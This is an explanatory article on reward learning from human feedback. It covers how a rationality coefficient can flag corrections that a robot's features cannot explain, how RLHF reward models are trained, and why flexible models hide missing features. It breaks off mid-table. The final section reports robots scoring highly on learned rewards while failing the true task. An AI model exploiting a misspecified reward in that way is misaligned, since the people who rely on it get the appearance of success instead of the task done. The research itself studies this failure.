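# Can a learned reward model notice human feedback it cannot explain?

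## What does it mean for a learner to notice feedback it cannot explain?

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want it to do from human input, instead of following a goal written by an engineer. The input may be a demonstration, a physical correction, or a choice between two answers from a chatbot. From this input the system learns a reward model, a function that gives a behaviour or a text a score meant to reflect what people want. Engineers then train or steer the system towards high scores. Roboticists use such methods to adapt a machine to its user, and developers of large language models (systems that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT) use a close relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

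Every method that learns a reward model from human feedback starts with an assumption about what a person could want. Sometimes the assumption is too narrow, and the feedback concerns something the learner cannot represent. Here, "noticing" means only that the learner computes a number that changes when the feedback fits none of the goals available to it, and that this number can then affect how much it learns.

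### One mug, one feature

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee. A person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, but the robot's software represents only one thing that a person might care about, the distance to the table. A push usually changes that distance a little, so the software wrongly learns that the person wants the arm to travel at a different distance from the table.

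Some definitions, with the mug as the case. A *reward function* assigns a number to what the robot does, higher for behaviour that people prefer. Summed over a movement, it scores the whole movement. (Roboticists often write a cost instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a reward can depend on: distance from the table, speed, the angle of the mug. Bobu and colleagues weight the features and add them up, which in terms of reward gives

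R(movement) = −(θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …)

where each Φ is the total of one feature over the movement and each θ is a weight that the robot has to learn. The mug example has a single Φ, table distance, and a single θ. A positive θ means that the arm should stay close to the table, a negative one that it should keep away.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of all reward functions the learner can represent, which here means every function that some value of θ produces. No value of θ rewards an upright mug. The mug's angle is therefore a *missing feature*, and the robot learns under *misspecification*, meaning that no function in its hypothesis space matches what the person wants. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on estimating the uncertainty of predictions, defines misspecification more generally as learning with a hypothesis space H that does not contain f*, the best possible predictor. *Unexplained feedback*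 is human input that is improbable under every reward function in the space.

Two other conditions resemble a missing feature. If the robot represented the mug's angle but nobody had ever corrected that angle, it would be an *underspecified feature*, which the learner can represent but has been taught little about. *Hidden context* consists of facts that shaped the person's judgement but are absent from the learner's input, such as who the person is. The mug's angle is not hidden context, because the positions of the robot's joints determine it, but the designer left it out of the reward.

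### A model of imperfect choice

Before a learner can treat a push as improbable, it needs some account of how wants turn into pushes. People are imprecise, so an account on which they always do the best thing would fail at once. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of reward times a constant, β:

P(person chooses a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b))

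The sum runs over every option b the person could have chosen, including a. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the person's effort from the reward, so a hard push that achieves little counts as a poor option.

At β = 0 all the exponents are zero, every option gets the same probability, and the formula describes a person who acts at random. As β becomes very large, nearly all the probability goes to the option with the highest reward. For example, suppose two options have rewards that differ by 1. With β = 0 the person picks the better option half of the time, with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 about 99%.

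A low β is ambiguous because there are two legitimate ways to read it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call β a rationality coefficient and interpret it as the precision of the person who gives the feedback. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the data and interpret it as *confidence*, a measure of how well the hypothesis space explains the input. A push from a clumsy person whose goal the robot can represent may therefore yield the same low β as a push from a skilful person whose goal it can't.

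A second complication is that doubling all the weights θ and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at one so that β values can be compared across hypotheses. Kaufmann and colleagues report the same difficulty for human feedback in general, where the data do not determine β without a known reward for calibration.

The Boltzmann model covers any number of options. With just two, A and B, it reads

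P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

and dividing top and bottom by exp(β·R(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B)))]

Setting β to 1, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as the common default, gives the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a person prefers A is then the logistic function, σ, of A's reward minus the other option's reward. This chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and rises towards 100% as the difference grows in A's favour.

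### How a language model gets its reward model

RLHF applies this two-option formula to text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic procedure in three steps.

Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Lambert gives an example where the difference is slight. A user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer rather briskly tells the user to practise the slides and get some sleep, and the other opens with sympathy before suggesting one quick practice run. Most people will have a view about which is better, but hardly anyone could write down the rule behind it.

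From many such choices the developers train the reward model. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into one score, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Training adjusts the parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison this amounts to making the following quantity small:

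loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to about 2.13, so a confident error adds far more loss than a tie. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, as Lambert points out. The formula no longer includes β because the standard loss fixes it at 1 for every comparison, but the network can scale its scores up or down instead.

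In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters towards answers that score higher. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include another term in the training objective, such as a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They note that without such a penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a language model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

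### Which hypothesis, whether any, and how familiar

A learner that receives a push or a comparison could be unsure about three things: which hypothesis is right, whether any hypothesis is right, and whether the input resembles its training data. People often call all three "uncertainty". *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) argues that confusing the first two causes the problem. Even methods that track uncertainty over the objective fail, because they consider which hypothesis might be correct but never whether any is.

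The mug shows how this happens. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a push:

P(θ | push) = P(push | θ)·P(θ) / Σ P(push | θ′)·P(θ′)

The sum in the denominator covers only the learner's hypotheses, so their probabilities add up to one even when all of them fit the feedback badly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person has 100 possible pushes to choose from and the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the person wants the arm close to the table, or the person wants it far away. The person pushes hard and mostly sideways to right the mug, and the arm happens to sink a little. Such a push wastes effort if the goal is to lower the arm, so at the β that the robot assumes, its probability is 1 in 1,000 under the "close" hypothesis. Under the "far" hypothesis, it is 1 in 10,000. With equal starting odds, the result of Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio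 of these probabilities, which is ten to one, so the robot becomes 91% confident in "close". A second push like it raises that to 99%, and a third to 99.9%.

So the robot ends up nearly certain of one hypothesis, even though both are wrong. The first push was already evidence that both were wrong. A person pushing completely at random would have produced it with probability 1 in 100, ten times the probability under the better hypothesis. If the robot estimates β instead of fixing it, the estimate moves towards zero. At β = 0 all hypotheses make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the robot's initial probabilities unchanged. Bobu and colleagues build their method on this effect, and in their mug example it greatly reduces the unintended learning about the table.

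Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, generalize the distinction. They call the gap between the learner's chosen hypothesis and the best one in its space *approximation uncertainty*, and the gap between that best hypothesis and the ideal predictor *model uncertainty*. More data of the same kind shrinks approximation uncertainty and, for a consistent learner, eventually removes it. It does not remove model uncertainty. If a reward cannot represent the mug's angle, a thousand more pushes to right the mug will not change that. They count both as *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge, unlike the aleatoric uncertainty of a coin toss. But learning normally takes the hypothesis space as given, so the epistemic uncertainty a method reports tends to be about which hypothesis in that space is right, and this is what the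 term usually means. *Ensemble disagreement*, the spread of scores that several separately trained reward models give the same item, is one attempt to measure this kind of uncertainty.

To measure model uncertainty directly, a learner would have to compare whole hypothesis spaces, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman don't think is feasible in practice. Estimating β is more modest. It only measures how well the best hypotheses in the learner's own space explain the feedback compared with random choice.

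Familiarity is separate from both. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the model trained on. The push that rights the mug need not be one. It can happen in the same kitchen, with the same mug and a force well within the usual range, and table distance still cannot explain it. If the robot is then moved to a new house with a much higher table, and the person presses the arm straight down towards it, the surroundings are unfamiliar, but the hypothesis that the person wants the arm close to the table explains the push well. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would therefore miss the push that points to a missing feature and flag the one that doesn't.

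### From a named feature to a network

The robot and the language reward model use the same model of choice, and the last stage of their calculations is similar. The final layer of the language reward model multiplies a list of numbers by a list of weights and adds up the results, as the robot does with Φ and θ. But an engineer chose the robot's Φ, named it and fixed it before anyone touched the arm. The numbers that reach the reward model's final layer have no names. A network with very many parameters produces them, and training on the comparisons changes them along with the weights.

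Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that for learners as flexible as deep neural networks, model uncertainty "essentially disappears", because the best hypothesis in so large a space comes very close to the ideal predictor. The ideal predictor makes the best prediction the inputs allow, but it doesn't fully account for what people want, because hidden context is by definition not among the inputs. For example, an annotator might choose the brisk answer about the presentation because she has read ten sympathetic ones that morning. The text doesn't record this, so a model given only the text would treat her choice as chance. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time, and they object that current techniques treat such differences as noise when they may be real disagreement.

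Bobu and colleagues tested their method only on motion planning with low-dimensional hypothesis spaces. They expect it to work less well in richer spaces, where some hypothesis will fit almost any single piece of feedback and the method will mistake a misfit for slight noise in the human input. Fixing a detected misfit would also be harder in a language reward model, because the engineer has no list of features to check. When β falls on the robot arm, the engineer can look at its one feature, see that the mug's angle is missing, and add it.

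## How did the robot detect corrections outside its features, and how well did it work?

The use of β as a measure of confidence began with drones. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a small quadcopter around a walking person. The software predicted her path by assuming she would take the most direct route to a known spot. In one example, she walks around a coffee spill that the software does not represent, so the prediction is wrong, and a quadcopter that relied on it could come too close. To prevent this, the software estimates β from her movements, choosing among about ten possible values. When she leaves the predicted route, the estimate drops, the predicted positions spread over more of the floor, and the quadcopter flies more cautiously, even though the software still does not represent the spill.

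In 2018 Bobu and colleagues applied this idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The arm uses β to set how much it learns about its own goal, whereas the quadcopter used β to predict where someone else would go. The group's 2020 paper extends the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole task. Demonstrations are easier to handle because the calculation can run after the person has finished.

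### Demonstrations

The robot's task was to move a cup of coffee across a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to a spot just above a table. Bobu and colleagues gave the software three features: the squared speed of the arm summed over the movement, distance from the table, and closeness to the laptop, which counts only within a fixed radius. The weights on these features form the vector θ.

The software considers a limited set of weight vectors. Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. One of these is all zeros and drops out. The others are rescaled to length one, and some then coincide (a weight of 0.5 on the table alone becomes the same vector as a weight of 1 on the table alone), so 19 remain. The software pairs each of them with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and starts by giving all 171 pairs the same probability. For each pair it then computes how probable the demonstration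 was:

P(demonstration | θ, β) = exp(−β·θ·Φ(demonstration)) / Σ exp(−β·θ·Φ(x))

θ·Φ is the cost function, a weighted sum of the features. Ideally the sum in the denominator would include every movement the arm could make, but there are infinitely many, so Bobu and colleagues use 1,500 sampled trajectories. They draw a random weight vector for each one and use an optimiser to find the best movement for those weights. They concede that they can't justify this sampling theoretically but say it works well in practice.

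A poor fit lowers β because a high β makes higher-cost trajectories much less probable. Suppose a demonstration's cost is 0.1 higher than that of the lowest-cost trajectory under some weight vector. At β = 100, the demonstration is about 22,000 times less probable than that trajectory, but at β = 0.01 the two are equally probable to within about a tenth of a percent. So a high β remains probable only with a weight vector that makes the demonstration one of the lowest-cost movements available. If no weight vector does, the probability moves to the lowest values of β, where the demonstration barely distinguishes between the 19 vectors.

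Bobu and colleagues first illustrate this with single demonstrations. When a computer-generated movement kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the software assigned the most probability to the correct weights, at the highest β. When a person attempted the same movement, the software still favoured the correct weights, but at a lower β. They then generated an optimal movement for keeping the cup away from the person's body, which the software did not represent. This time the software spread the probability almost evenly over all the weight vectors, at the lowest values of β. Clumsiness could not explain the low confidence, because an optimiser had produced the movement.

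Twelve people then guided a real arm with seven joints, after some practice. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights, and the other two came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 lowered the most probable β from 100 for one good demonstration to about 1, but also made the software more certain of the correct weights. So β can fall while the evidence for a correct hypothesis grows, if some demonstrations are sloppy.

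When the participants instead had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every weight vector, and combining the 12 demonstrations lowered it further. These results support the method, but they are only the shapes of probability distributions for a dozen people. Bobu and colleagues did not set a threshold for β in advance and count how often the method was right.

If the most probable β is below some threshold for every weight vector, the robot can ignore the input or stop and ask the person. It can also plan without a threshold, using the average cost under its current probabilities. Poorly explained input hardly changes those probabilities.

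### Corrections and wasted effort

A push is harder to handle because the arm has to respond while the person is still holding it, and updating a whole grid of weights (θ) and β values would take too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, without using θ, and then update θ.

When the person pushes the arm, the software smoothly bends the arm's planned trajectory in the direction of the push. It treats the bent trajectory as the one the person wants and computes its features. The method makes the strong assumption that people first decide what feature values they want and then choose a push that achieves them with little effort.

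Under this assumption, the software only has to compare the push with other pushes that would have had the same effect on the known features. These pushes all have the same feature cost whatever θ is, so θ cancels out of the Boltzmann formula, leaving only effort. Let u be the push, a list of torques at k joints, and let ‖u‖² be its effort, the sum of the squared torques. Let u* be the smallest push with the same effect on the known features. Then ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² is the wasted effort, which no known feature accounts for. The 2020 paper multiplies it by a constant, λ, that sets how much effort counts compared with the features.

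The Boltzmann formula still contains an integral over all the alternative pushes. Bobu and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on u*, which leads to

log P(u | β) = (k/2)·log β − β·λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + constant

The first two terms pull β in opposite directions. A high β describes a person whose pushes cluster tightly around the cheapest one. Probability is then more concentrated there, which the first term rewards. The second term penalises a high β in proportion to the effort that the push wasted. The most likely β lies where the slope of the whole expression is zero, at k/(2β) = λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²). Rearranged, this is the estimator:

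β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The number of joints, k, appears because people are slightly imprecise at every joint, so some waste is normal and increases with the number of joints.

In the mug example, the software represents only the distance from the table. For simplicity, suppose the push has a downward part and a sideways part, and only the downward part changes that distance. Let k = 7 and λ = 1.

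Suppose the person pushes down with strength 3 and sideways with strength 1. The effort is 9 + 1 = 10. The smallest push with the same effect on the table distance is the downward part alone, which takes an effort of 9. She wasted 1 unit, so β = 7/2 = 3.5. Suppose instead that she wants to turn the mug upright, and pushes down with strength 1 and sideways with strength 3. The effort is again 10, but an effort of 1 would have had the same effect on the table distance. She wasted 9 units, so β = 7/18, or about 0.39.

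The formula counts wasted effort in absolute terms, so a forceful person can seem harder to explain than a gentle one with the same aim. If somebody pushes in the same direction as in the case where β was 3.5, but twice as hard, the effort is 40, of which 36 is necessary. The waste is then 4, and β falls to about 0.88. A perfectly efficient push wastes nothing, so β is infinite. Bobu and colleagues mention the option of adding a prior on β, which can keep the estimate finite.

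### From β to a smaller update

A β of 0.39 means little on its own, because β depends on λ and on the feature. Bobu and colleagues therefore told participants what to correct, so they knew whether the robot's features could explain each push. They computed β for each push and fitted separate curves to the values for explained and unexplained pushes.

When a new push arrives, the software checks how probable its β is under each of the two curves. Starting from even odds, it obtains p, the probability that the known features explain the push. People often change more than one feature by accident, so the software makes this calculation separately for each feature, with separate curves. It then updates the weights:

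new θ = old θ − α·w·(Φ(bent trajectory) − Φ(planned trajectory))

Here α is a step size. If the push lowers the arm, the difference in table distance is negative and its weight goes up, so in future the arm stays closer to the table. Earlier methods used the same rule with w = 1 for every push. In the new method, w can take any value from 0 to 1:

w = p·A / (p·A + (1 − p)·B)

A measures how well the new weights account for the change in the features, and B is how probable the same change would be if it were random noise around the planned trajectory. A depends on the new weights, which the rule is supposed to calculate, so the software has to solve the equation numerically.

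For example, suppose a β of 0.39 is four times as probable under the unexplained curve as under the explained one (an invented figure). Then p = 0.2. If A and B are equal, w is also 0.2, and the weight on table distance changes by a fifth as much as it would under the older rule.

Someone still has to choose how widely the noise in B spreads. Bobu and colleagues show that if the spread is far too wide or far too narrow, B becomes negligible, w goes to 1, and the robot learns from everything again. They recommend tuning the spread on the labelled pushes. λ rescales the β values of the labelled and new pushes alike, so its value makes no difference as long as it stays the same.

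In the mug example, a person repeatedly pushes the arm to keep the mug upright. When β is fixed, the weight on table distance fluctuates and the arm's path oscillates. Estimating β keeps the path smooth, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

### Testing the estimate on recorded pushes

To check whether β distinguishes explained from unexplained pushes, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 more people. While the arm carried a cup, each person had to use a single push to correct either the distance from the table, the distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The arm followed a fixed trajectory and did not learn anything. Afterwards, the researchers analyzed the recorded pushes while varying which features the software represented. The same push could therefore count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another, with no difference in the person's skill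 or strength.

β was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). If the label made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. For unexplained pushes, the estimates were close to zero. For explained ones, they had a higher average and a much wider range, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people made the corrections. The recordings also confirmed that there was a problem to solve: unexplained pushes changed the known features by a non-negligible amount, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

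A small p-value is evidence that the difference is real, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. By a standard conversion, an F of 9.91 with 521 residual degrees of freedom means that the label accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β left unexplained by the rest of the analysis, so most of that variation was between pushes with the same label. Since the unexplained pushes cluster near zero, a high β is probably good evidence that the known features explain a push. A low β is weaker evidence that they don't, because a badly executed explained push can also produce one. This is a reason to turn β into a probability and shrink the update gradually, as the method does, instead of discarding every push below a cut-off.

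### Testing the robot with people

The next study, with 12 participants, tested whether the estimate improves what the robot learns. None had used the arm before, though 10 had a technical background. In each of four tasks, the arm made a mistake while carrying a cup to the table. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the software represented the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The participants did all four tasks with both the older rule and the new one, in random order, without knowing how either rule worked. Before each task, Bobu and colleagues showed them the faulty movement and then the desired one, so that everyone would teach the same thing.

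The main measure was regret, the gap in feature values between the desired movement and the one the robot made. The new rule significantly reduced regret for unexplained corrections (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference for explained ones (p = 0.9991). A second measure, the total distance the weights moved during learning, shows whether the robot kept revising what it had learned. This distance was also significantly shorter with the new rule for unexplained corrections (p = 0.0025), with no significant difference for explained ones (p = 0.1584).

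In a survey, participants reported fewer problems from unintended learning, such as having to undo the effects of their own corrections, with the new rule (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot did the task the way they wanted and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between the rules. This makes sense because the method can keep the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but cannot supply the missing feature.

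The study is good evidence that estimating β prevents some false learning on this arm. It is weaker evidence that the method does not worsen performance when the features are adequate. The regret results show no sign that it does, but failing to find a difference among 12 people does not show that the two rules perform equally well. The calibration curves also came from people's earlier pushes on the same arm, some of which corrected the height and angle of a cup, the same two faults as in the user study. It is therefore unclear whether the curves would work for a kind of missing feature that had not come up during calibration.

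The comparison also included only one alternative, the rule that updates every feature after every push. An earlier method updates only the feature that a push changed most, and according to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), it also reduces unintended learning. Bobu and colleagues included this rule as an option in their released code, *beta adaptive pHRI*, but did not test it in the user study. This rule would not help in the mug example, where the software has only one feature, so that feature always changes most.

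### When a known feature explains the wrong thing

The method sometimes failed in another variant of the demonstration experiments. Participants again had to keep the cup away from their bodies, a requirement the software again did not represent, but they started in a different position. As a result, some of the paths that avoided the person also stayed well away from the laptop. For one such demonstration, the software wrongly reported high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies. For one of these demonstrations, β was low under every weight vector, as it should have been.

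With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was lower than when people really had been avoiding the laptop, although the robot still slightly favored the laptop hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they think the robot either finds a reasonable way to do the task through a different feature or has low confidence. That is true while the laptop stays where it is, but if someone moves it, a robot that learned to avoid the laptop will no longer keep the coffee away from the person. More data helped only because some participants happened to move in a way that distinguished the two explanations. If all 12 had taken the wider path, each demonstration would have made the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

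The same thing can happen with a push. Suppose a person presses the arm straight down because the cup is about to hit a lamp, but the software represents only the distance to the table. Pressing straight down is also the way to bring the arm closer to the table with the least effort, so β is high and the robot learns to stay near the table. The test therefore measures whether the known features could account for the feedback, not whether they were the reason for it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* avoids some of this ambiguity by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the change.

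The software also made the opposite error, with a feature that it did represent. Participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement. The best movement was therefore to lower the cup to the tabletop immediately and then slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which looks more natural. The software treated their movements as noisy and could not clearly identify the correct weights from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12 together, with a reasonably high β. Bobu and colleagues point out that this problem could be extreme for features learned by complex function approximators, such as neural networks, because people may find them very unintuitive to demonstrate.

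The problem here arose because the software's model of a good demonstration differed from the participants'. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. Later research gives some reason to doubt the model's assumption that people choose an efficient push for a definite purpose. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite an earlier study of theirs in which people sometimes made unnecessary corrections when the robot seemed more competent. An unnecessary push could easily get a low β even if the software represents everything the person cares about.

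*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaced but not necessarily the best or least effortful one available. In 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the corrected movement with the one it replaced was particularly effective for inferring a person's goal. Comparing moments in the robot's movement before the person stepped in predicted well when people would intervene. Combining both kinds of comparison worked well for both purposes, including for people who were not in the training data. But the comparison between the corrected movement and the one it replaced does not use u*. Any correction that improves on the robot's plan fits the assumption, however much effort it wasted on something else, so wasted effort can no longer reveal a missing feature.

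### What the test relied on

The method of Bobu and colleagues depended on four conditions, and another learner would need to meet them or find a substitute:

1. Few features. The demonstration experiments used three, and the released code offers four: table distance, cup angle, distance from the person and distance from the laptop. With ten features and three possible values for each weight, the demonstration grid would have 59,049 combinations before rescaling. The calculation for pushes grows only in proportion to the number of features, but Bobu and colleagues still expect misfits to be harder to notice in richer hypothesis spaces.

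2. A fixed reward scale. For demonstrations, fixing the length of the weight vector at one gives β a stable meaning. For pushes, λ ties β to physical effort.

3. A cheapest alternative that the software can compute. It has to know what other pushes were possible, what each would have done to the features and how much effort each would have taken. Even on the arm, the numerical search for u* can fail if it starts from a bad guess. For demonstrations, the 1,500 sampled trajectories stand in for the alternatives.

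4. Calibration data with the right labels. The researchers knew which pushes were explained because they had told people what to correct and had chosen the robot's features themselves. In somebody's kitchen, nobody gives such instructions, and Bobu and colleagues say that they cannot yet automate the calibration.

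## Why does a more flexible reward model make missing structure harder to notice?

Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. They write that in more expressive hypothesis spaces "there might always be some hypothesis that explains the input". They consider the problem fundamental, because a single demonstration or data point can't reveal misspecification in such a space. They think a richer space still needs a test for misspecification, since even a complex model may leave out something a person wants.

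In a later paper from the same group, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a person who shows a robot arm how to keep a cup away from a laptop. A flexible learner that works directly from the positions of the arm and the objects could explain this demonstration in many other ways, for example that the person wanted the cup upright or likes curved movements.

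### Counting the answers that a reward can fit

The effect of flexibility is easy to calculate when the feedback consists of comparisons. Suppose a person compares 12 pairs of movements and picks A or B each time, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns of answers. For each pair, the learner computes the difference in features, Φ(A) − Φ(B), which is a list of d numbers, one per feature. A linear reward with weights w predicts A if w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is positive and B if it is negative. A linear reward can fit a pattern if a single w predicts all 12 answers.

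With one feature, w is a single number and only its sign matters, so the learner can fit just two of the 4,096 patterns. Thomas Cover published the count for any number of features in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one comparison at a time. Let C(n, d) be the number of patterns that d features can fit in n comparisons. Take one of these patterns and add another pair. If all the weights that fit the old answers agree about the new pair, the pattern extends in only one way. If some of them make the new pair an exact tie, a tiny change in the weights can produce either answer, so one pattern becomes two. Requiring a tie uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of patterns that split in this way is C(n, d−1). Therefore

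C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

Applying this repeatedly gives

C(n, d) = 2·Σ binom(n−1, i), with i running from 0 to d−1

where binom(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n−1. The formula assumes that the feature differences are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. For 12 comparisons it gives:

| Features | Patterns that fit, out of 4,096 | Share |
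|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 134 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 2,048 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 100% |

Suppose the person's choices depend on something unrelated to any of the learner's features, so the answers are effectively random relative to those features. With three features, the chance that some set of weights fits all 12 answers is only 3.3%, so the learner will usually find a misfit. With six features the chance is 50%, and with 12 a perfect fit is certain, so the engineer learns nothing from it.

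The formula also shows that one comparison is never enough to reveal a misfit, because even a single feature can fit either answer. A single push on the robot arm could reveal a misfit because some of its effort was wasted, but a choice between A and B has no such effort to measure.

Cover's count applies to fixed features, whereas a language reward model also adjusts its features during training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. A model that gives each response a single score still cannot fit the comparisons of a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

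Zhang and colleagues also tested this in practice by replacing every label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. An image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters still learned to reproduce every training label. On new photographs it was right 9.78% of the time, about as often as guessing, whereas the same network trained on the true labels reached about 86%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels.

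A random label is an extreme case of a missing feature, because nothing in the photograph determines it. Yet training gave little sign of this. It took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels and needed no new settings. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, stopped one of the networks from fitting the random labels, but most of the others still fit them.

These networks were image classifiers, but a flexible reward model can overfit too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and a flexible network can overfit the comparisons used in that regression. Developers can limit memorisation by stopping early or by training on each comparison only once. This makes the training error more informative, but developers still can't tell from it whether the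 remaining errors come from noise or from missing structure.

A perfect fit is not evidence of failure either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks able to fit random labels still generalise well on natural data. Whether a model generalises depends on which of the many perfect fits training finds. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), when the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many weight directions label the training data correctly, but only some of them generalise. For a linear classifier, gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. That direction depends on the geometry of the examples and need not match the person's reason for choosing.

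### Confidence without a scale

On the robot arm, β had a stable meaning only because the weight vector had a fixed length. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models from comparisons, fixes the scale of a Bradley–Terry model by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Even then, the comparisons determine the weights only if the feature differences vary in every direction of the feature space, which is impossible with twelve comparisons and thousands of dimensions.

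Fixing the reward's scale gives β a meaning again, but it doesn't make β a good test in a flexible space. Suppose the two options in each of 12 comparisons differ in reward by 1, and the reward predicts nine of the 12 answers correctly. The best-fitting β makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share, so σ(β) = 9/12 and β is about 1.1. With 11 correct answers, β is about 2.4. With all 12 correct, there is no best value, because a higher β always makes the answers more probable.

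*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) makes the same point about a model's weights, whose size acts as β in a standard reward model. If a model can classify every training example correctly, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow towards infinity.

Together with Cover's count, this means that confidence can be highest when a good fit is least informative. If a person answers 12 comparisons by flipping a coin, a learner with three features estimates a finite β about 97% of the time. A learner with 12 features always fits the answers perfectly, so its best-fitting β is infinite. In practice, early stopping or a penalty on large weights keeps β finite, but its value then partly depends on when the engineer stops training or how large the penalty is.

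A network can also hide a misfit by making its scores more similar. Suppose a reward model scores A 2.2 points above B in a certain kind of comparison, which at β = 1 predicts that people choose A 90% of the time. They choose it only 60% of the time, because something missing from the model also affects their choices. If the reward has few features, changing this gap would also change its other predictions, so the best correction may be to lower β. Fitting β to these comparisons alone, with the gap still at 2.2, would give about 0.18. A flexible network can instead shrink the gap to 0.4 for these comparisons without changing its other scores. Its prediction is then right on average and β stays at 1, but A and B now look almost equally good.

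### Stand-ins for what is missing

A flexible model can hide a missing feature without memorising anything, by using another feature that happens to vary with it. The robot arm made this mistake when some participants avoided the laptop while trying to keep the cup away from their bodies, even though its three features gave it few possible substitutes.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robots. They generated the preferences from a known "true" reward so they could later compare the learned reward with it. They trained a robot on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to get a mixture of good and bad movements. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 of these movements and labelled the one with the higher true reward in each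 pair as preferred. They then trained a small network to learn a reward from the labelled pairs, and ran reinforcement learning for a million steps to find behaviour that scored highly on it.

The table shows three of the tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot has to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on the person's arm.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
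|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

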